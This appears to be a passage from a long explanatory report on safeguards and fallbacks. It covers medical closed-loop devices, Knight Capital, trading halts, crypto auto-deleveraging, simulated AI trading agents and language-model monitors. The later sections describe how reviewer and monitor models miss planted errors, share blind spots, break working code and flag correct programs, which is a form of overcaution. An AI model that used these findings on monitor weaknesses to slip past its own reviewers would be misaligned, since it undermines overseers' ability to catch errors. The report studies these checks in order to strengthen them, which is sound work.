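The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices is not binding and leaves makers to set most of the numbers. The agency asks them to start by considering how quickly the patient's body responds to treatment, how much that varies between people and over time, and what might disturb it, such as a meal or another drug. They should then show that the device stays within its specifications under the worst conditions they can foresee, including a noisy sensor, missing data and a pump that fails to deliver.

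Makers should establish a sensor's accuracy across its whole range of readings, its delay, and any drift over time. The guidance says that a sensor accurate enough for a person to use may not be accurate enough to control a device. This distinction is sensible because a person can notice when a reading makes no sense. Makers that build a device around another company's sensor should also review the sensor's recalls and injury reports, and explain how their design deals with them.

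Makers can't test every combination of patient and fault on real people, so the guidance allows for tests on simulated patients, either entirely in software or with the real pump connected to a computer model. The model used for testing should generally differ from the one used to design the algorithm. An algorithm tested on the model it was built around will look better than it is, because both contain the same mistakes about the body. Makers should also compare the testing model's predictions with data from experiments or patients that they did not use to build that model.

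The guidance also recommends that, if the instructions rely on the user to notice danger and step in, the maker provide test results showing that users can do so. Makers should test for complacency and for automation bias, the tendency to believe a machine without checking. Training may let users experience automation failures so that they learn to recognize them.

The guidance also warns that a device can hide a patient's decline by compensating for it. If a pod leaks, for example, the software could keep glucose normal by ordering more and more insulin. The guidance therefore recommends showing users how much the device is delivering now and has delivered in the past. It also recommends logging every mode change, including each entry into a fallback, and how often people intervened. A manufacturer that collected those logs from all its pumps could count needless suspensions directly, without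 waiting for customers to report injuries.

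## Trading halts, automatic liquidation and AI trading agents

A correction in a financial market can affect everyone who trades the same asset, unlike an insulin pump's corrections, which affect only its wearer. Exchanges pause trading when prices move too fast, brokers block orders that exceed set limits, and crypto exchanges close the positions of traders who are running out of money to cover their losses. These measures can protect one trader while harming others. For example, a forced sale limits one trader's loss but lowers the price for everyone else, which may force more sales.

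### Knight Capital's missing limit

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share trading, published its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Its servers still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded so that it could stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

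In July 2012 Knight began replacing Power Peg with new code, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached that server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

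Knight's systems had detected parts of the problem. Before the market opened, they sent staff 97 emails, each with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Another program recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send that information to the router.

The account that collected the stray trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. If the unwanted positions grew steadily to their final total of $6.65 billion, they passed $2 million in about a second. Knight's main risk monitor relied on people to watch it, but it did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The firm did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group.

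Staff made things worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders were still arriving, and in the old code the flag started Power Peg, so those seven servers began to malfunction too. Going back to the previous version is a reasonable first guess when trouble follows an update. Staff did this by hand, but an automatic rollback would have had the same result. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders even if nobody knew the cause, but the SEC found that staff had no clear guidance on when to do that.

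Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset credit and capital limits. In October 2011, ten months before the runaway orders, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set live prices. Knight fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

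### Kill switches, price bands and halts

A kill switch blocks a firm's new orders and cancels those still waiting. It would have suited Knight because staff can use it before they know what has gone wrong. The firm still holds whatever it has already bought, and someone must decide how to sell it.

Exchanges also limit how fast a price can move, whoever is trading. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes the American version, Limit Up-Limit Down. The rule sets a band around a reference price, roughly the average price over the last five minutes. In August 2015 the band for large stocks was 5% either way for most of the day and 10% in the first 15 minutes. With a reference price of $100 and a 5% band, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses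 for at least five minutes.

Trading also halts across the whole market when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close, according to the SEC.

A trading halt gives people time to spot a mistake and buyers time to arrive. It also stops investors from selling when they may badly need to, and removes a price that people use to value other things. Both harms belong in C_false, and losing the price does more harm when many assets halt at once.

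### August 2015: halts that hid prices

On the morning of 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading in individual securities 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these halts were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most such products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets but trade like a single share. The affected products averaged more than three halts each, and one ETF was halted 11 times, according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017).

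An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy the fund when it costs less than the shares it holds and sell it when it costs more. To do this they need prices for those shares. The New York Stock Exchange was late to open many stocks that morning. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) found that by 9:35 the exchange had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there. The shares did trade elsewhere, but traders had less reliable prices to work from, and many offered to buy far less than usual. Fund prices fell, which triggered halts, and the halts left traders with even fewer prices.

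The damage was uneven, even among three funds that tracked the S&P 500. In two of them, the gap between buying and selling prices was about six times its usual size. Trading in the third, the iShares fund, halted twice, and between the halts its gap widened to more than 250 times the average. All three held nearly the same shares, so bad news about the companies can't explain the difference.

The disruption also reached options, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price. When an ETF halts, its options halt too. Even while trading was open, though, options on ETFs that had halted went longer without firm quotes. Dealers may have held back because they weren't sure they could trade the ETF to offset their risk. Or the same rush of selling may have disrupted both markets. The SEC's analysis was too preliminary to separate the two explanations.

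Gerig and Murphy found that funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds with the largest drops in available orders were five times as likely. This suggests that real stress triggered the halts, even if the halts then added to it. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes a complaint that five minutes was too short for the underlying markets to settle, so some funds were soon halted again. A longer halt would have helped those funds but hidden their prices for longer.

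The market-wide halt had a different problem, which was stale data. It depends on the official S&P 500 index, which used Friday's closing prices for any New York stock that had not yet opened. The index fell by at most 5.2%, while the real-time value of its shares fell by 8%. If the index had used current prices, it would have passed the 7% threshold and halted the whole market. A halt might not have been better, since the largest S&P 500 fund was back above its opening price by 9:40. But trading continued because the index was out of date, not because anyone had decided to let the market recover by itself.

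### January 2016: does an approaching halt speed up selling?

China introduced a market-wide trading halt at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5% from its previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. According to Jian, Zhu and colleagues in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 pm on 4 January, the first trading day, and the 7% limit at 1:33 pm, within seven minutes of reopening. On 7 January it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58 am, with about a minute of trading between the two halts. The regulator then suspended the system, saying it had amplified the market's swings (BOFIT, 2016).

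Critics blamed a "magnet effect". An investor who plans to sell gradually over the afternoon might sell everything immediately if the index is down 4.5% and a halt may come at 5%, because they might not be able to sell later. When many investors do this, they cause the halt they were trying to avoid. The same problem could affect any safeguard if people can see its threshold and dislike what happens when it is reached.

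The evidence is mixed. Jian and colleagues examined second-by-second data on Chinese index futures, contracts that follow the index. As the halt approached, neither the likelihood of further price falls nor ordinary volatility rose, which counts against the simplest version of the claim. But sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones, and demand to trade immediately rose. The researchers found no such increase in jumps in a comparison period that had no circuit breaker but included a move large enough to trigger one.

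*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which volatility rises sharply near the threshold, making a halt more likely, and reports that market data support this. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) concludes that the Chinese halts failed to calm the market and delayed its adjustment to new prices.

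The best evidence on the other side comes from the United States, where trading halted across the whole market four times in March 2020. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before these halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. Exchanges run the halts, so their trade body has an interest in the result, but the finding is specific enough for others to check.

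Both results could be right. The first American halt comes after a 7% fall and the second after 13%, whereas China's thresholds were only two points apart. After the first halt, an investor in Shanghai had good reason to expect that the market would soon close for the day. China's system also produced only four halts, over two days, in a market that had fallen 45% the previous summer without halts. Hui Chen told MIT Sloan that the experiment was clearly unsuccessful, but asked what had caused the failure and whether a different design could have prevented it. The case against closely spaced thresholds is much stronger than the case against halts in general.

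### Forced liquidation and auto-deleveraging

Crypto exchanges rarely halt trading. Instead, they rely on liquidation, which means closing the positions of traders who are running out of money. Liquidation matters most for perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. Every contract has a buyer, who gains if the price rises, and a seller, who gains if it falls, so one side's profit is the other's loss.

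Suppose Ann buys contracts on 10 coins at $100 each and deposits $100 as security, known as margin. Her position is worth $1,000, ten times her deposit. The exchange liquidates her position when her remaining margin drops below 5% of the position's value, which happens at a price of about $94.74. If it can sell her contracts at $92, she loses $80 and $20 of her margin is left. At $90, she loses all of it.

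If the price falls so fast that the best available price is $85, Ann loses $150, which is $50 more than she deposited. Exchanges keep an insurance fund for such shortfalls. If the fund can't pay, the exchange may close a profitable trader's position to cover the shortfall, which is called auto-deleveraging.

Suppose Bob sold contracts on 10 coins at $100 each. At a market price of $85, he is $150 ahead. The exchange closes his position against Ann's at $90, the price at which her margin ran out. Bob receives a profit of $100 instead of $150, and the books balance. Exchanges usually rank traders by profit and leverage and close the highest-ranked traders' positions first.

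Bob may lose more than the missing $50. If he also owned 10 coins and had sold the contracts to insure against a fall in their price, gains on one had been offsetting losses on the other. Closing the contracts balances the exchange's books, but Bob still has the coins and is no longer protected. If the price then drops from $85 to $70, he loses another $150.

On 10 October 2025 President Donald Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices collapsed within hours. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in a day, a record. That figure counts the full size of the positions closed, so traders' losses were smaller. In the example, a $1,000 liquidation costs Ann at most $100. Several exchanges, including Hyperliquid and Binance, resorted to auto-deleveraging.

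Some of the liquidations were probably false triggers. Binance used prices on its own exchange to value some of the assets that traders had deposited as margin. One was USDe, a token meant to stay at one dollar. It fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere, so traders could be liquidated for a margin shortfall that existed only at Binance's price. The company later paid about $283 million to users affected by this and similar price gaps. A monitor that compared prices on several exchanges would have been more likely to avoid these false triggers.

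Exchanges defend auto-deleveraging as a way to stay solvent. Once Ann's deposit and the insurance fund are used up, no money is left to pay Bob's last $50. An exchange that promises it anyway may fail and lose every customer's deposit. Traditional futures markets can call on member firms for more money after a default, but a crypto exchange often has no practical way to pursue an anonymous trader. Closing positions immediately also avoids selling more into a falling market.

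Critics reply that auto-deleveraging takes money from traders who did nothing wrong, when they most need their hedges. The exchange also sets the size of its insurance fund, and it has a reason to keep the fund small, because a bigger fund ties up money while auto-deleveraging costs the exchange nothing directly.

The solvency argument justifies having some last resort, but not using it early or ranking traders without regard to whether they are hedged. To judge whether an exchange had to use its last resort, outsiders would need to know how much was left in its insurance fund, which positions it closed and at what prices.

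### AI agents with brokerage accounts

Language-model agents now trade real money. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) give RockAlpha and Composer as examples, and note that the retail broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026. They examined 15 academic designs, which builders of commercial products often copy, to find out what safeguards such agents are likely to have.

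None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. TradingAgents, the most popular design, took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration. None of the papers describes a system that both tracks where news comes from and requires a second source before acting on it.

Seven designs have public code, but none of that code enforces a loss limit or a position cap outside the model. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, a rule that sells once losses reach a set level, but its code contains neither. These designs are research prototypes, and none of the code can place an order by itself. A company that connects one to a brokerage account could add the limits, so these findings don't show that commercial agents lack them.

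Wang and Saxena then tested how three models would trade: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model held 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold. In half the cases it received an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole holding.

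All three models also sold every time in response to a real hoax, the fake press release that cut Emulex's value by $2.2 billion in 2000. They responded differently to a false message that hackers posted on the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. Luna nearly always held its shares, citing the need for confirmation. Gemini sold only 28% of the time when the message named Barack Obama, and often identified it as a known hoax. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold 96% of the time. Gemini had apparently memorized this hoax but not learned to doubt similar reports, and that would not help it detect a new one.

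### A crash made of small sales

One agent selling 300 shares does little harm, so Wang and Saxena put hundreds of agents in a simulated market. The share's true value stays at $100. Simulated investors who know this buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. If someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price should fall by about $2.50, the point at which these investors buy 200 shares a second. In the simulation, it fell by 2.6%.

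Four hundred agents owned the same number of shares between them. After the fake headline, nearly all of them sold within one four-minute decision cycle, and the price fell by 9.6% on average. The headline caused a crash of at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300 or more. These agents interacted only through the price, but agents that exchange messages can also mislead one another.

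DeepSeek tended to sell when the price had dropped sharply and its holding was losing money. In a simulated crash started by other traders, with no attacker involved, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. When the agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fell by 35.9%.

The researchers tried three safeguards. A "fast path" froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall, without input from the model. Hard limits capped each agent's holding and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. A corroboration rule let agents act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. The table gives the average deepest price fall. All rows except the first are for 400 DeepSeek agents.

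| Safeguards | Fake headline | Ordinary large sale | Crash begun by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast path | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Corroboration prevents the crash caused by the headline but doesn't help when agents are reacting to prices. It also needs independent sources. When the check wrongly let the headline through to half of the 400 agents, as might happen if a second outlet copied the first, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

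The most useful result is that an agent at its loss limit should stop trading rather than sell its shares. Agents that stopped trading after a 3% loss no longer deepened the crash, but when they sold at that point instead, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The first sales pushed other agents to their limits, and those agents sold in turn, so a stop-loss that is sensible for one investor is dangerous when hundreds have the same one. Forced liquidation can cause the same chain reaction on a crypto exchange.

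The American price bands did not help against the headline. They never triggered a pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the reference price fell along with the market. If a $100 share falls steadily by $2 a minute for four minutes, it ends at $92, down 8%. But its average price over the last five minutes is $96.80, so the lower edge of a 5% band is $91.96, still below the share's price.

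The fast path reacts to movements within a minute, so it catches such falls, but it also triggers falsely. With 400 Gemini agents, which bought dips and moved the price themselves, it fired an average of 2.4 times per calm hour. At ten minutes each, those freezes would take up about 24 minutes of the hour. Loosening the threshold reduced the rate to 1.5 per hour. With DeepSeek agents, the rate was 0.6 at the original threshold.

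The simulation may understate the risk of halting. Its buyers always return because they know what the share is worth, so an agent rarely ends up worse off for having stopped trading. When Wang and Saxena tested a case in which true bad news cut the share's value by 8%, agents that sold without controls still left their investors worse off than holding would have. But in that test the value fell once and did not change again. If a company were heading for bankruptcy, an agent that stopped trading at a 3% loss and kept its shares could lose nearly everything.

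The number of agents needed for a crash is also uncertain. When agents made decisions at widely different intervals, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, but 600 crashed it in 97%. The simulated share was thinly traded, and in a market five times as deep, a crash took about 1,500 agents, or 1% of Robinhood's total, all trading the same share on the same model's decisions. That is unlikely on an ordinary day, but more likely when a dramatic headline appears about a popular stock.

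### Regulators in 2026

Officials have begun to ask about this risk. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI trading agents, including whether they might all trade the same way. A survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer found that 72% of American banks had no kill switch for AI models or no procedure for reporting their failures.

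Older rules cover part of the problem. The market access rule that Knight broke applies to brokers whatever software their customers use, and EU rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. These controls are well suited to a single firm whose software malfunctions, but less suited to 400 customers who each sell 300 shares they own, because each order is small, valid and within its limit. A broker could detect the pattern by counting how many of its AI-run accounts are selling the same share at once, but it would miss agents whose owners use other brokers.

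## Language-model agents that check their own work and each other's

In the simulated stock market, a fake headline did no damage when trading agents had to confirm it with an independent second source. An agent that writes code or a report often has no such source, so developers have a language model check the work instead. The checking model is the monitor, and the fallback is usually a rewrite. There are five common arrangements:

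- In self-review, a model rereads its work in the conversation that produced it.
- In fresh-session review, a new conversation receives the finished work without the history behind it. The reviewer can be the same model or a different one.
- In voting, several agents answer separately and software picks the most common answer.
- In debate, agents read one another's answers and may change their own.
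- With a coordinator, one agent divides up the task and checks what the others return before combining it.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model may leave a mistake in its answer because it cannot recognise the mistake, or because it can but does not. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the wrong answer is at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there.

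Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

On average, 14 open models with no special training in reasoning had a blind spot of 64.5%, meaning that their rate of reaching the right answer was 64.5% lower after their own errors than after a user's. For example, a model with that blind spot that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error would reach it only 28.4% of the time after its own. The problems ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics.

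Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. This suggests that the models had the knowledge to correct most of these errors but needed a prompt to use it. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because ordinary training conversations go straight to a polished answer and the typical one contains no word such as "wait" or "however". Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

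Tsui inserted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it does not measure the share of mistakes that models miss in ordinary use. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the models as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have been unable to recognise many of the rest, whether in a user's message or in their own output.

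### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Adding "Wait" gave ordinary models much of the same ability, raising DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy from 57% to 90%. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, averaged 91%.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that ordinary models mostly backtrack after an obvious problem, such as a contradiction or a failed check, while reasoning models also question steps that look fine. A model that waits for a contradiction will miss an answer that is wrong but consistent.

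A model may also correct an error without showing the correction in its written reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted errors in models' reasoning on school mathematics problems. R1 models left the error in the reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Counting corrections by reading the reasoning would therefore miss nearly all of R1's. Qwen3-4B openly recovered from 42.7% of the errors.

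### Review in a fresh session

If models correct errors more readily when someone else seems to have made them, giving a model its own work in a new conversation should help. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models back 89 programs that they had written, all with mathematically proven security holes. The models identified 70 of the programs as vulnerable. Because the test included no secure programs, a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

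*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared several kinds of review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and then looked for the errors under four conditions. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that matched a planted error.

| Review by the same model | F1 | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
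| Fresh session, finished work only | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% | 22.7% |

Of the three alternatives, the fresh session clearly beat only the second review in the same session. In the paper's first version, Song claimed that it beat all three. Song narrowed the claim after discovering that, in one run of self-review, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files, so the model might not have produced them. Without that run, the fresh session's advantage over a single self-review could easily be due to chance.

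This benefit is much smaller than Tsui's blind spot might suggest. A likely reason is that Claude Opus 4.6 has less of a blind spot than the models Tsui tested. A request to review the work may also have the same effect as "Wait", even in the original conversation. The reviewer missed more than 70% of the planted errors under every condition.

### Review by a different model

A different model may find different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews, each done in a fresh session, on the same 30 pieces of work. Two reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%).

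However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining gap could be chance. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer than Claude, rather than because it was a different model. Claude's score may also have been too low, because the scoring software matched findings to errors partly by Korean keywords and Claude wrote many of its reviews in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

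A reviewer allowed to replace the work can also make it worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review programs for 116 contest problems. The reviewer could not run the draft, and the program it returned became the final answer.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
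| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 3 of the 10 faulty ones (30%) and broke 13 of the 106 working ones (12%). At those rates, review fixes more drafts than it breaks only if more than 29% are faulty (12 divided by 30 + 12), and fewer than 9% of Claude's were. Claude had more to fix when it reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, 28% of which were faulty. It was also more accurate, fixing 79% of the faulty drafts and breaking 6% of the working ones.

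The harm from GPT-5.5's reviews is less certain than the benefit from Claude's, because the harm was only just statistically significant. Requiring reviewers to produce a test that the draft fails before replacing it would take little effort, and would probably have stopped them from breaking most of the 13 programs.

### Shared blind spots

A second checker adds much only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives a formula for the chance that one agent makes an error and another fails to catch it. The same mathematics gives the chance that two checkers both miss an error:

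*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the proportion of errors that each checker misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses.

Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the correlation between them, ρ, is 0 and both checkers miss 1% of errors. If ρ is 0.1, that share nearly doubles to 1.9%. If ρ is 0.5, it is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. If the checkers are identical, ρ is 1 and the share is 10%, so the second checker adds nothing.

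Song's counts give a correlation of about 0.31 between the two models' misses in the mixed pair. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. Both models missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli calculates that differences in difficulty explain only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

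A standard formula converts this correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent votes. The number for *k* judges is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), so nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 9 / 4.12, or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges can't raise the number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

Models also make similar errors on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

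Using models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no direct relationship between the two models. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors. If that continues, models will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but a second model checking the first will catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

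### Voting and debate

Voting works well against random slips. If a model gets a sum right on most attempts, sampling several answers and taking the most common one removes many of the mistakes. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that voting raised the average accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 72% to 77% across seven tests. It also found that voting accounts for most of the gains people had credited to debate.

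Voting can be less accurate than using the best model alone when models share errors. Fifteen models voting on questions about Colombian law scored 84.3%, while the best of them scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which one. Kohli's panel beat its best member on only one of three datasets, by 0.2 points, which could be chance.

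Theoretical results differ on whether debate between agents should help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) summarises two of them. Hu and colleagues prove that debate can beat voting under certain conditions, in a model where agents use one another's answers as evidence about the problem. Choi and colleagues show that if the agents are alike and each simply updates towards its neighbours' answers, debate does not change the expected share of correct answers. If 60% of agents start out right, some groups will settle on the right answer and others on the wrong one, but the average across groups stays at 60%.

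Experiments mostly favour voting over debate. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate among small models beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of four tasks. But voting on nine separate answers did at least as well as debate with the same amount of computation, and beat it by 2.3 points on a common-sense test. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange.

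One advantage of debate is that it can overturn a wrong majority. Teams of different models did this in 63.7% of cases and teams of identical models in 42.9%, which is a good reason to mix models if they are going to debate at all.

Evidence from outside the panel can also correct a majority, but its effect is limited if it counts as only one vote. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one judge with a signal from a separate verification step. This improved decisions only where the vote was close, and in the main experiment only 199 of the panel's 569 errors were in close votes. *JuryProbe* (2026) takes the more promising approach of identifying where judges tend to accept the same false claims and sending those claims to be checked against evidence.

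### A coordinator that checks results

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tested whether teams of agents do better than a single agent. They ran 260 configurations, combining nine models from three companies with five architectures and six sets of tasks. They matched the prompts, tools and total computation, so a team had to share the amount of computation available to a single agent.

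The table gives averages across all six sets of tasks. The task-level figures are calculated from the success rates.

| Architecture | How agents communicate | Success rate | Trace-level error factor | Task-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Not applicable | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | They don't; software joins their outputs | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | They debate | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
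| Centralised | Through a coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | Through a coordinator and directly | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The 17.2-fold and 4.4-fold figures are trace-level measures, which use the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work comes from coordination failures. They are not rates of wrong answers. A single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so a team could not fail 17.2 times as often.

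The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues report a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than the average success rates imply. On those averages, independent agents failed 18% more often than one agent, while a team with a coordinator failed about as often as one agent. The independent teams were also a weak comparison, because no step compared their answers or took a vote.

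Across all the tasks and team designs, the average change from using a team instead of a single agent was −0.3%, but results varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. On planning in a Minecraft-like crafting game, independent agents succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% for a single agent, a relative loss of 70.0%.

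Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents: one can read the news, another the company's filings, and a third can study its operations, before the coordinator compares their findings. Crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order, but the teams divided this work too. One agent looked up a recipe while another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, so the teams used their budget on messages instead of the task.

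The best-supported finding is that extra agents tend to help less, or do harm, once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Newer models will exceed that rate on more tasks, so teams may become less useful as models improve. But the finding applies to agents that share a fixed budget. A company that paid for a full budget for each agent might get more from a team.

Coordinators reduced some kinds of error. Agents forgot or ignored earlier information in 8.3% of cases with a coordinator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. In hybrid teams, which also let agents message one another directly, the rate of misunderstandings and conflicts between agents was 12.4%, compared with 1.8% with a coordinator alone.

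### Tests outside the model

Ordinary software can check some things without relying on a model's judgment. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) studied a tool that combines such checks with an auditor model from a different company than the model that wrote the work. One of the software checks traces every number in a scientific report to its source.

That check flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results files or logs. It flagged none of the 25 reports whose false result also appeared in the results file and the log. The auditor model flagged 23 of those 25, 21 of them for a sound reason. Of 140 faulty datasets, software caught 92 and the model caught 65; together they caught 112.

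The auditor was much weaker on general-purpose code. Over eight readings, it flagged 30% of defective programs and 16% of correct ones. The defective programs had all passed the visible tests, so their faults were hard to find. If 10% of 1,000 such programs were defective, the auditor would correctly flag 30 and wrongly flag 144. Combining 20 readings from three families of auditors raised the detection rate to 48%, but also raised the false-flag rate to 36%.

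Clarifying the task can reduce false flags without adding another model. On scientific code, the auditor at first objected to correct programs because they solved only one step of a larger problem. When Dong specified that the program only had to solve that step, false flags fell from 68.7% to 36.0%, but detection also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

Some faults may be impossible to find by reading alone, because the program breaks a requirement that the written specification does not state. Dong examined 57 defective programs that three families of auditors had all missed. Two model raters judged, perhaps wrongly, that in 44 of them the specification did not settle what the hidden tests required.

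### Choosing a check

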